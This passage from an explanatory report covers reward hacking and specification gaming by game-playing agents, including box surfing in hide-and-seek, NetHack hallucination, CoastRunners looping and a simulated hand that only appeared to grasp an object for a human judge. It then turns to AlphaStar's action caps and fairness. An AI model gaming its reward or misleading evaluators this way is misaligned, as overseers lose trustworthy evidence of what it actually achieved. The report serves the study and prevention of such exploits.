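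The reason is probably that a longer description makes new states too easy to reach. The software divided each number into 30 intervals. The position of one box on the floor takes two numbers, which gives 30², or 900, possible states, and the agent can reach a new one only by moving the box. If rotation and velocity add three more numbers, there are 30⁵ states, about 24 million. A small nudge to the box then produces a state the agent has never visited, and the agent gets as much reward for it as for carrying the box across the room.

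Baker and colleagues also tried random network distillation, a curiosity method designed for long state descriptions. It rewards an agent for reaching states where one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states. With the full description, this method did slightly better than counting visits.

OpenAI concluded that competition is likely the more scalable way to produce skills that people recognise, since the curious agents moved objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion" while the competing agents built shelters. The comparison is less useful for studying loopholes, because it measured how far agents and boxes moved, and a box can move a long way without any exploit. The two groups also had different rewards, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having an opponent from that of having a goal. For four of the five follow-up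 tasks, the researchers also removed the ramps from the arena in which the curious agents trained. Agents can climb onto a box only from a ramp, so those agents could not have discovered surfing however long they trained.

Rewarding curiosity can also lead to exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played the video game Pokémon Red and earned a reward for each screen that looked different from those it had seen before. It stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Its designer fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens. This flaw is more in the reward than in the game, but a win-or-lose reward doesn't have it.

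### A pretrained model plays hide-and-seek

The agents in *AgentGarten* (October 2026) played far fewer games than those in the 2019 study. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled both the hider and the seeker. Its network did not change, so it could keep what it learned only in its written notes.

Each side kept its own short notes, which began empty. After a round, it reviewed its programs and the images it had received, looked for what had gone wrong, and wrote down a lesson. In the published examples, a hider moved a panel to block an entrance, and a seeker carried a ramp to an inner wall and climbed over. In another game, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

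*AgentGarten* reports no exploit in hide-and-seek, and it does not report that the hiders learned to keep the ramps away from the seekers, the defence that gave the 2019 seekers a reason to surf. It does not give the total number of games, but the seekers needed about fifty to start crossing walls. Over fifty games, a trick with a 1 in 100 million chance per episode would have a 1 in 2 million chance of happening by accident. A model that finds an exploit in so few games must find it some other way, such as by reasoning about the physics or recalling a description of the trick. It is also unclear whether surfing was possible in this version, because it would require a force that works off the ground.

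The same system practised in four other simulated worlds, none of them competitive. In one, two cars had to swap ends of a bridge wide enough for only one of them, and in another, two dogs herded sheep into a pen. In these two and in a third, where a loader moved rocks in a quarry, the designers told the model in its instructions that repeating a goal would not earn more points, so they had evidently thought about shield-farming strategies in advance. There are no reports of exploits in these worlds either, but each ran for only four rounds with one recorded result per round, which is far too few to compare with hide-and-seek.

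### Experiments that remove the competition

A few studies have compared training with and without a learning opponent, but they measured performance rather than whether agents found loopholes. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, a 2017 paper on a family of mathematical games between an attacker and a defender, compared two ways to train the defender. One defender trained alone against an attacker that played perfectly, and the other trained alongside an attacker that was also learning. The second defender did noticeably better against a new kind of attacker. The learning attackers did worse against a learning defender than when they trained alone.

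*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a language model that learns by putting bugs into software and then repairing them. Training on both tasks gave better results than training on either one alone. The repair-only version practised on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, which were similar but did not adapt to its progress. This suggests that a partner that keeps changing is useful, at least for performance.

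Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, found no benefit from competition. A model wrote legal arguments, a periodically updated copy of it attacked them, and the model earned a reward when its argument survived. A second model trained the same way but without the opponent or the survival reward. A separate judge, blind to which model wrote each argument, preferred the competitive model 28 times and the other 29 times, with 9 ties. With a stronger opponent, the judge preferred each model 32 times. The samples are small, and Kim acknowledges that this single-author pilot study can't rule out a modest effect.

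Kim's survival reward was also faulty. It checked whether the opponent cited the same legal authorities as the model answer, but a good opposing lawyer cites different ones. The part of the reward that depended on the opponent therefore had almost no effect, and the score measured only how many of the expected authorities the model had cited. Comparisons of competitive and non-competitive training need a check that the opponent affects the reward.

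There is no known controlled comparison of how often agents find exploits with and without competition. Researchers could run one in a small version of hide-and-seek, using Roth and colleagues' approach of putting several known loopholes into the simulator and having the software record each use. To detect surfing, the software could check whether a seeker is off the floor and holding a box that is moving under it. Researchers would also need to watch a sample of games, because software that detects known exploits will miss new ones.

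Comparing four groups of seekers would distinguish between the main explanations if all four had the same network, batch size and number of episodes.

| Group | Hiders the seekers face | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Hiders that learn alongside them | The full effect of competition |
| Recorded opponents | Hider policies saved from another self-play run, in their original order | Whether the hiders must react to these particular seekers |
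| Fixed forts | Scripted hiders that build forts and leave the ramps alone | What the number of episodes achieves by itself |
| Fixed forts and locked ramps | Scripted hiders that also lock the ramps from the start | Whether the defence is enough without the earlier stages |

If the number of episodes explains most exploits, all four groups should find them at similar rates. If seekers surf mainly because a defence removes the intended solution, the third group should surf much less than the first two. The fourth group has the strongest reason to surf but gains nothing from learning to climb ramps along the way. If it rarely surfs, the order in which the seekers meet their challenges also matters.

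The researchers should record separately whether a group ever finds a loophole and whether it still uses that loophole at the end of training. Self-play groups might well be the most likely to find one and the least likely to still be using it, because the hiders make the seekers look for new tricks and then learn to block those tricks.

The experiment would need many more training runs than the 2019 study had. With three runs in each of two groups, there is a 1 in 10 chance that every run in one group finds the loophole and none in the other does, even if the groups are really the same. Detecting a difference between 30% and 60% of runs with the usual 80% reliability takes about 40 runs per group, or 160 in all. Small samples have misled researchers here before. In one of Kim's tests, the competitive model was about 29% better over 18 cases but slightly worse when the number of cases rose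 to 29.

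## How do designers tell a creative strategy from a bug?

Baker and colleagues present box surfing as evidence that competition builds skill, yet they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments would rule out. A designer has to choose between these views before deciding what to do about a trick. Removing it may keep the agents from learning something they should, but leaving it in may teach them skills that are useless outside the simulator.

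### Move 37 and the flipped block

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which had trained partly by self-play, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, it played a shoulder hit on move 37, placing a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Go players learn to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver of DeepMind recalled, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, that players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

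Krakovna and colleagues contrast Move 37 with the behaviour of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up and placing the block is hard, so the arm learned to flip it over, which put the bottom face on top.

Krakovna and colleagues trace both results to the same ability to find ways of scoring that people had not thought of. AlphaGo's specification was right because its goal was to win and its simulated games followed the rules of Go. The Lego reward did not require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, or its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and they add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Designers can still ask more specific questions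 about a strategy.

### Did the designers foresee it?

Surprise alone doesn't make a strategy a bug, because any strategy that designers learn something from will surprise them. DeepMind's team didn't plan AlphaGo's Move 37, just as OpenAI's team didn't foresee box surfing in hide-and-seek.

A more useful question is whether the designers foresaw the features that a strategy depends on. Move 37 depends only on the rules of Go. Surfing depends on a movement force that still applies when the agent is off the floor, and forcing ramps out of the arena depends on a flaw in how the simulator handles contact. Hiders can run away forever only if nothing encloses the arena. In the food-protection game, hiders could pen the seekers into a corner because the seekers could still be pushed while they were unable to act.

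This question separates Move 37 from all four tricks, but it doesn't separate the tricks from one another. The researchers treated those differently. They penalised hiders for leaving the arena, left surfing alone, and praised the "strong collaborations" between the hiders that penned in the seekers. The answer also depends on the designers' memory. After watching an impressive strategy, they may persuade themselves that they always meant to allow it, so their answer is more reliable if they wrote down their assumptions before training.

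### Would it work in the real world?

Baker and colleagues value hide-and-seek partly because it is "physically grounded", so it is fair to ask whether a strategy would work with real objects. Real ramps don't pass through walls, and a person can't ride a crate by pushing on it. If surfing doesn't count for this reason, surf defence hardly counts either, because hiders have little reason to lock spare boxes that nobody can ride. Someone who accepts only physically possible strategies would therefore count four stages instead of six.

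The answer also depends on what the agents represent. They are spheres that push themselves along without legs or wheels. A person could not surf, but a strong enough drone could sit on a box, hold on to it and drag it across the floor, because its propellers push against the air.

A strategy that would work in the real world can still be unacceptable. People could run away behind a board or fence in others who had agreed to stand still. Dharna and colleagues give an example from electronics. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors, the components that normally set the frequency. One physical circuit earned a nearly perfect score without generating a signal of its own. It acted as a radio, amplifying signals from nearby computers that were steady enough over the two milliseconds that the scoring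 program sampled.

### Would human players accept it?

Children who play hide-and-seek usually agree on a boundary and expect the hiders to leave the seeker alone during the count, so they would probably object to a hider who left the neighbourhood or fenced in the seeker. Surfing is harder to judge because it can't happen in a playground, and video game players often accept moves that no human body could make, as long as everyone knows about them.

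Experts' first reactions to an unusual strategy can be misleading. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat top professionals, partly by betting many times the amount already in the pot. Strong players had mostly avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play. Noam Brown, who led the project, said the professionals came away wanting to use these bets more, and that the bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. AlphaGo's Move 37 had a similar history. Go players now study AlphaGo's ideas, and Marc Lanctot, who worked on the program, cites a 2023 paper that found human play had improved as a result.

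In both cases, experts had thought the moves were bad, not unfair. Whether players would want to change the rules after seeing a strategy is a better question than whether they like it. Go players responded to Move 37 by learning it, while hide-and-seek players would probably respond to endless running by agreeing on a boundary.

### Can the opponent answer it?

Hiders can counter box surfing by locking their boxes, but seekers have no comparable counter to a ramp outside the arena or to a pair of long boxes that shut them in a corner.

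Dharna and colleagues write that hiders who ran away endlessly would always win. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's post, hiders learned this strategy only "in rare cases". Both could be true, since the strategy was hard to learn.

A strategy can be legitimate even if opponents can't counter it. In surf defence, the hiders lock every ramp and box, which keeps the seekers out of the fort, and Baker and colleagues expect no further strategy to emerge in this environment. Pushing a ramp through a wall also leaves the seekers without a counter, but surf defence uses the lock action for its intended purpose. In other cases a counter exists but the opponent hasn't learned it, as when KataGo kept losing to ring attacks that human players can defend against. Designers should therefore ask whether the rules allow a counter, not only whether the current opponent has found one.

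### Does learning continue afterwards?

Some exploits end the arms race between hiders and seekers. If the hiders remove both ramps, the seekers have little left to learn. When hiders settled on running behind a box, training did not progress past two stages.

Surfing, by contrast, led to a further stage. The agents' other skills also kept improving while it was in use. Baker and colleagues took policies from each of the six stages and trained them further on a separate task, in which an agent has to find a box, lock it and return to where it started. Performance rose with every stage, and the policy from the last stage did 20% better than the one from the first. This doesn't show that surfing helped, only that it didn't get in the way. (On tasks that involved building things, later stages were no better than earlier ones.)

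A Minecraft project at OpenAI shows the opposite case. Agents were rewarded for obtaining certain items, and one found that it could make an item appear in its inventory by clicking on the recipe and closing the window too early. The agent was rewarded for the item but couldn't use it, and without a working crafting table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, one of the game's simpler tools. The researchers thought this was the main reason its training failed. Another agent, which had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games, did not have this problem.

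Designers can find it difficult to tell a creative strategy from a bug during training. In hide-and-seek, ramp defence seemed for a long time to be the last strategy the agents would develop, and a designer who checked then might have removed the ramp locks. Good solutions can also end learning, as when a player alone on a Go board learns to line the edge with stones.

### Where the answers conflict

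The table applies these questions to the four tricks and to Move 37. Some of the answers are judgements, especially those about human players.

| Question | Surfing | Ramps forced out | Endless running | Seekers penned in | Move 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the designers foresee the features it uses? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Would it work in the real world? | Not for a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
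| Would human players accept it? | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
| Do the rules allow an answer? | Yes | No | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Does learning continue? | Yes | Probably not | No, in two settings | No later stage reported | Yes |

Move 37 passes every test, and forcing out the ramps passes none. The other three tricks fall in between, and their ranking depends on which test matters most. Someone who wants realistic physics would rank surfing below endless running, while someone who wants the competition to continue would rank it much higher.

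Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the researcher's purpose. Researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can achieve the goal it was given, so a loophole doesn't matter to them and may even be a good sign. But someone who wants a robot to stack blocks needs the intended result. Baker and colleagues were doing both kinds of work, so their two views of surfing are compatible. Surfing is good evidence for their claim that competition produces a series of strategies and counter-strategies, but it is a defect in an environment meant to teach skills for the physical world.

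This also limits how much the lack of an objective test matters. Whether a box could move that way in reality is a factual question, and so is whether the hiders can counter the strategy. Deciding which of these facts count is subjective, but a designer can do that before training starts.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Where it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the physics | The cause is a known flaw in the simulator | Slower simulation, and old results are no longer comparable |
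| Add a penalty | Software can easily detect the trick | Agents may avoid nearby behaviour that is legitimate, or find another route |
| Add walls | The trick depends on open space | Less variety, and new surfaces to exploit |
| Randomise | The trick needs particular conditions | A wider range of situations to learn |
| Restrict actions | The trick needs a command that agents can do without | Legitimate uses of the command disappear too |
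| Leave it to opponents | The rules allow an answer | Agents spend training on the trick and its counter |

Changing the physics removes a trick more reliably than adding a penalty, but it can add a lot of computation. Halving the simulator's time step, for example, roughly doubles the physics calculations in every episode, and in OpenAI's standard set-up the agents needed 31.7 billion time steps just to reach ramp defence. Existing policies may also stop working, because they have adapted to how boxes and ramps behaved before the change.

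Designers can easily add a penalty for a trick that is easy to define. Software can check whether an agent has left a square by comparing two coordinates with a limit. Surfing is harder to define because a seeker may briefly stand on a moving box for ordinary reasons. A penalty for that could discourage seekers from climbing at all.

Walls can provide material for the next trick. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first versions of hide-and-seek had no boundaries, and OpenAI stopped endless running by adding walls as well as a penalty. Hiders later learned to push ramps at just the right angle into a corner, so that they went through the wall. The food-protection game had walls too, and its hiders used a corner as half of their trap. (In the published version of hide-and-seek, the outer walls were present only in some episodes, so the penalty still had work to do.)

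Restricting actions can also backfire. In the food-protection game, freezing the seekers made them easy to pen in. Designers often restrict an agent's speed and view when it plays against people, but they do this to make the contest fair.

Randomisation works if it makes a trick unreliable. Suppose that a trick works in a share q of episodes. When it works, it earns G points more than ordinary play, and when it fails, it earns C points less. It is worth trying if qG > (1 − q)C, or

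q > C / (G + C).

If forcing out a ramp gained the hiders 40 points and a failed attempt lost them 10 points in wasted preparation time, the trick would be worth trying on average if it worked in more than 20% of episodes. To discourage it, randomisation would have to make it fail at least 80% of the time. Agents that can see an attempt has failed may also give up early, which reduces that loss and makes the trick harder to discourage.

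Baker and colleagues don't list collision physics among the features they randomised. Varying the stiffness of contacts or the thickness of walls, a form of domain randomisation, would be a better defence against agents forcing ramps out of the play area. It would do little to prevent surfing, which depends on the move action.

Designers can also reward agents for staying in a particular area. In a variant of hide-and-seek that tested where hiders would build their forts, Baker and colleagues placed five food pellets near the centre. Each pellet gave the hiders 1 point per step if they were all hidden and one was close enough to eat it. A team that ran away could earn 1 point per step, and a team in a fort around the pellets up to 6, so hiders would have had little reason to run even without a penalty. The agents still went through the first four stages of the original game. However, the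 food reward means the game is no longer purely about hiding, and it could have loopholes of its own.

Designers can leave a trick in place for the opponents to counter, which preserves the environment and gives both sides something to learn. OpenAI could do this with surfing because the hiders had a counter, although small teams often lacked the time to use it. This would make less sense for agents that later have to control real robots, since both sides would spend millions of episodes on a kind of movement that is impossible in the real world.

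### How designers find exploits

None of these remedies helps until somebody notices the trick. People usually notice by watching games, as the StarCraft researchers did when they found units handing control back to the game's own AI. Dharna and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent for the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. When the researchers looked at its games, they saw that it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so that monsters changed their appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted it as the real one.

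Watching agents play can miss rare tricks. If agents use a trick in a fraction f of their games, an observer has to watch about 3/f randomly chosen games for a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 3,000 games for a trick that appears once in 1,000. Observers can also misjudge what they see. In a 2017 experiment, a person judged from video whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

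Statistics can cover every game, but most measure behaviour that can also have innocent explanations. Checking assumptions that should never fail may be more useful. In the food-protection game, for example, if the seekers move during preparation, something has pushed them. Counting the ramps inside the arena at the end of each episode would reveal any that hiders had forced out. Such checks cover only the assumptions that designers have thought to write down.

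Designers can also compare two measures that should agree. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored on average 20% more than human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared. It did not finish the race, so recording finishing times would have revealed the problem. In NetHack, an agent's success rate conflicted with the depth it had reached in the dungeon.

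Games against outside opponents can expose a weak training partner, but they can't separate a brilliant strategy from an environment exploit. A brilliant strategy should work against outside opponents, as when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but so should an exploit. To tell them apart, a designer still has to remove the suspected feature from the environment.

Designers can also train agents to look for exploits. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at the games company Electronic Arts trained a series of simulated hockey forwards, each of which received no reward for repeating an earlier forward's shots. The forwards found six exploits that human testers had also found, but people still had to decide which strategies were exploits and whether a fix had worked.

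Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same NetHack environment without discovering the hallucination trick. Designers therefore have to repeat their checks whenever they improve the learner, even if the environment hasn't changed.

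## Did AlphaStar's action limits make its StarCraft II matches fair?

DeepMind limited how often AlphaStar could act in all of its games against people. In the first games, which DeepMind announced in January 2019, the limits still allowed bursts of precise control that no person could match, so those games weren't fair. DeepMind then tightened the limits. In the online games it reported that October, AlphaStar acted about as fast as good human players but still had some advantages in precision and information.

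### Why speed is a loophole

StarCraft II players command their armies in real time with a mouse and keyboard. Professionals make more than 300 actions per minute (APM), according to Scientific American. Vinyals and colleagues write that the game's design assumes human limits on reaction time and speed, and that removing them "changes the nature of the game". No rule forbids giving 10,000 orders a minute, because no person could do it, but a program connected directly to the game can, and earlier StarCraft programs did.

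Extra speed is worth a lot in a fight. Suppose a player has N Stalkers, Protoss units that shoot from a distance, and the enemy concentrates its fire on one at a time. Each Stalker survives τ seconds of this fire. If the player leaves each one to die where it stands, the first shoots for τ seconds, the second for 2τ, and so on. In total, the army gets

τ(1 + 2 + … + N) = τN(N + 1)/2

If the enemy kills N Stalkers one at a time, taking τ seconds for each, they get a total of N(N + 1)τ/2 Stalker-seconds of shooting. If the player instead pulls each Stalker back just before it dies, and it keeps shooting from behind the others, all N shoot for the full Nτ seconds. That gives N²τ, which is 2N/(N + 1) times as much. Ten Stalkers do 82% more damage this way, assuming that the enemy's fire stays constant.

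Saving damaged Stalkers takes one accurate order every τ seconds. If τ is half a second, the player has to pick the right Stalker out of a crowd twice a second, or six times a second across three simultaneous fights. A human player can do this for only a few units, so the balance between unit types depends on most damaged units dying.

The loophole is in the interface, as it was for the snowball player that could throw at every time step. DeepMind's researchers knew about it and tried to close it by capping AlphaStar's actions.

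### The matches against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, beating Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played Zerg.

According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the program used the game's raw interface. It received a list of units and their properties instead of images, and it gave orders directly, without a mouse. It also saw the whole map at once, apart from areas none of its units could see. A human player sees one screenful in detail, plus a small overview map, and has to keep moving the camera.

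DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar still switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, similar to the two professionals. But it didn't have to use any actions to look around, and it could still see one fight when it turned to another.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, listed AlphaStar's action caps in reply to players' questions online. AlphaStar was limited to 600 actions per minute (APM) over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds. The system dropped any actions above these limits. Vinyals said the values came from human statistics.

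The 600 APM cap allows an agent 50 actions in 5 seconds. If it uses all 50 twice in a row, it reaches the 15-second cap of 100 actions and has to stop for the next 5 seconds, but those first 10 seconds are long enough to decide many battles.

An agent can act very fast in a fight and still have a low average. For example, it could make 100 actions in a 10-second fight, do nothing for the 5 seconds before and after it, and make two actions a second for the other 40 seconds of the minute. It would stay within all four caps and average 180 APM, less than half of MaNa's average. No cap covered periods shorter than 5 seconds, so the 50 actions allowed in 5 seconds could all come within one second.

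### What the critics said

DeepMind's announcement included a graph in which AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), MaNa 390 and TLO 678. Many viewers thought this comparison was misleading. Five days later, DeepMind added a note that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys and the way he assigned units to groups, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

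The fourth game against MaNa drew the most criticism. MaNa had built his army around Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers, but AlphaStar attacked it with groups of Stalkers in three places at once and won. A commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) attributed many of the wins to "completely inhuman stalker micro" (detailed control of units in a fight). MaNa said online that unit control was AlphaStar's best quality and that it won because of its mechanics, meaning how well it carried out its orders.

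Aleksi Pietikäinen wrote the best-known critique. According to a summary in the LessWrong forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second. AlphaStar could reach the rates that alarmed viewers without breaking its caps, because DeepMind capped the agent's own actions, whereas StarCraft's counter scores an order with a target as two points and a selection of units as one. If an agent action bundled a selection with a targeted order, 50 of them in five seconds would meet DeepMind's 600 APM cap but show as 1,800 APM on the game's counter.

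Pietikäinen also had a theory, reported by Boing Boing, about why the caps were so loose. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, and human players often click repeatedly to no effect. He suggested that AlphaStar couldn't unlearn this habit, so DeepMind had to raise the caps to leave room for useful actions. He thought the program then used the extra room for superhuman bursts of actions in fights. Vinyals confirmed that the agents often repeated orders needlessly because they had learned by imitation, but nobody has shown that DeepMind chose those caps for this reason.

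### Why raw APM misleads

Korzekwa (2019) examined the recorded games in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies progress in AI. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar looked slower by the usual measures. It averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and in its fastest five seconds it reached 495 APM to MaNa's 615.

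The two peaks consisted of very different actions. MaNa's came early in the game, when he kept switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either any new orders. AlphaStar's came near the end, in the battle that probably won the game. It picked targets, lifted enemy units off the ground and moved its own units into position while keeping up production at its base.

Even when human players reach high action rates with useful actions, some of those actions can be easy to perform. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, a top player, made about 100 actions, the same number AlphaStar's caps allowed. About a third of Serral's came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. A cap based on human statistics therefore includes many easy actions, and AlphaStar could use the same allowance entirely on hard ones.

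Korzekwa then measured the fastest five-second periods in 15 games between professionals, separating combat from everything else. Outside combat, players often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, they mostly peaked between 200 and 350, and he could not confidently identify any peak above 400 to 450 made up only of combat orders. In every game that AlphaStar won against MaNa, it reached nearly 500 APM or more in combat. In 14 cases, it averaged over 400 for five seconds with no wasted clicks.

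He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. He acknowledges that he judged by eye what counted as combat, that he isn't an expert player, and that his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. His counts are also lower than DeepMind's, so they are best used to compare players. But the gap between AlphaStar's combat peaks and those of the professionals is large and consistent with what MaNa said.

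A former semi-professional player, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argued that AlphaStar had won a completely fair fight because being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly. This is a reasonable view of thinking speed, which does separate strong players from weak ones, but people also need time to move a mouse to a small target, which AlphaStar didn't have to do. DeepMind also wanted to test decisions rather than speed, and Vinyals said that the team was not interested in StarCraft with unlimited APM.

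### The match with a camera

After the ten games, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera and could see details and act only within its current screen. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, it was almost as strong as a new agent that used the raw interface. Both exceeded 7,000 in Match Making Rating (MMR), the Elo-like scale that Blizzard, the game's maker, uses to match players.

DeepMind took this as evidence that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions and not through "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It changed the view but left AlphaStar's speed advantage in place, so it provides little evidence about the effect of click rate or reaction time. The leaderboard also measured strength mainly against other agents, which might not exploit the weaknesses that a person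 would look for.

MaNa beat the camera version of AlphaStar in a live match on 24 January. He repeatedly flew a transport ship in and out of its view, and it marched its whole army back and forth in response. The camera may have caused the loss, since the agent had to remember what it could no longer see. But this version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as little time, and they lost 94% of their games against those stronger agents. MaNa might also have found a weakness that all the agents shared. Korzekwa thinks the camera or the shorter training is a more likely explanation, but one game isn't enough to tell.

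### The tighter limits of October 2019

Vinyals and colleagues reported a new version of AlphaStar in *Nature* on 30 October 2019. They write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers. They worked out the match conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees.

The main change was to the action caps. A monitoring layer between AlphaStar and the game let through at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds. The table converts this limit to longer periods and compares it with the January limits.

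| Period | Most actions, January version | Most actions, October version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 | 22 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 66 |
| 30 seconds | 160 | 132 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 264 |

The new cap is only 12% lower over a full minute, but 56% lower over 5 seconds. DeepMind had left AlphaStar's sustained speed almost unchanged and cut the bursts that the critics had objected to. The comparison isn't exact because the new limit ignores duplicates, so needless repeated clicks no longer use up the allowance. This removes the problem Pietikäinen suspected.

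AlphaStar now also had to use a camera, and moving the camera counted as an action. For enemy units outside the camera view, it received only their position, their owner and a basic display type. It could place buildings only within the view, and cloaked units appeared in its list of units only if they were on screen.

There were also two delays. About 110 milliseconds passed between the moment AlphaStar observed the game and the moment its action took effect. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. An unexpected event happens, on average, at least halfway through such a wait, so the typical reaction time was at least

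370/2 + 110 = 295 milliseconds.

AlphaStar's average reaction time, like its average APM, doesn't show the extremes. If something happened just before AlphaStar looked, it could respond in about 110 milliseconds, faster than a person could.

TLO approved the conditions and said that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman". He noticed that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once, which suggests that the camera worked as intended. But he was a member of the team and an author of the paper, so his approval wasn't independent. MaNa, whom DeepMind thanked for his advice, said that the new restrictions made for compelling games and that he could still spot weaknesses.

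AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 MMR, which placed it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. About 180 players ranked above it. TLO's rating was about 6,336.

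### How fast the October version was

The cap of 22 agent actions in 5 seconds allows up to 792 actions per minute (APM) on the game's counter. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement, explains that one agent action can include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to 3 actions. Without this conversion, the cap is 264 actions a minute, which sounds slow for a top player.

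The game also reports effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out actions that change nothing, such as selecting the same unit twice. Vinyals and colleagues published both measures for AlphaStar and for human players on Battle.net. The last column of the table gives the rates that AlphaStar and the human players each exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | Player | Average APM | Average EPM | Peak EPM |
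|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 487 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 174 | 671 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 503 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 165 | 739 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 655 |
| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 205 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar acted more slowly than the humans with every race when all actions are counted. It was slightly faster on average when only effective actions are counted, because 81% to 92% of its actions had an effect, compared with 65% to 71% of the humans' actions. Its peak rates were lower by either measure.

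The human peaks may still exaggerate how fast people can fight. Holding down a key to produce soldiers counts as effective because it changes the game, which probably explains why the human Zerg peak is so high. EPM therefore fixes only part of the problem that Korzekwa found, since it removes useless actions but not easy ones. A fairer comparison would count only combat orders. Korzekwa looked less closely at games that players believed they had played against the new AlphaStar, and found that its peaks reached only about 380 APM and occurred outside combat. This is good evidence that DeepMind had removed the superhuman bursts, although he relied on players to identify the right games.

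### Whether AlphaStar still depended on speed

Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the action cap mattered by training new agents under different caps, using the same small-scale setup as in their exploiter tests. They then rated the agents by their results against a fixed set of other agents.

| Cap, relative to 22 actions in 5 seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
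| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the cap to 11 actions in 5 seconds lowered the agents' rating by only 4 points, so they didn't need all the speed they had. This also suggests that DeepMind didn't have to allow fast bursts, at least by October.

More surprisingly, looser caps made the agents worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that fast agents may spend more of their training refining unit control and less learning varied strategies. An exploit can hold back learning in this way, as running behind a box did in hide-and-seek. But all the agents trained for the same limited number of steps, so an uncapped agent might overtake the others with more training, once its unit control was good enough to win without varied strategies.

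We also can't tell from these results how much speed helped against people. The agents played other programs, which also have perfect aim, so fast control may be worth less against them than against a person. In the camera test, agents that had learned only from human games won 87% of games with a camera and 96% without one against the game's strongest standard built-in opponent. The camera is therefore a handicap, but the test doesn't measure how large it would be for a fully trained agent facing a professional.

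### What remained unequal

The October limits restricted how often AlphaStar acted, but not how accurately. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map in one action, whereas people drag a box around units or save them in groups. It chose target positions on a grid of 256 by 256 points, which made it less accurate than a person within the camera view but more accurate outside it. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these abilities, because it had learned from human play. They observed this in one trained policy, and further training could change it.

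AlphaStar also received information that people have to work out or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit, the time until a unit could attack again, and units hidden behind others. But it made mistakes that good human players rarely make. Korzekwa mentions that it trapped itself in its own base with its buildings and kept using tactics that weren't working.

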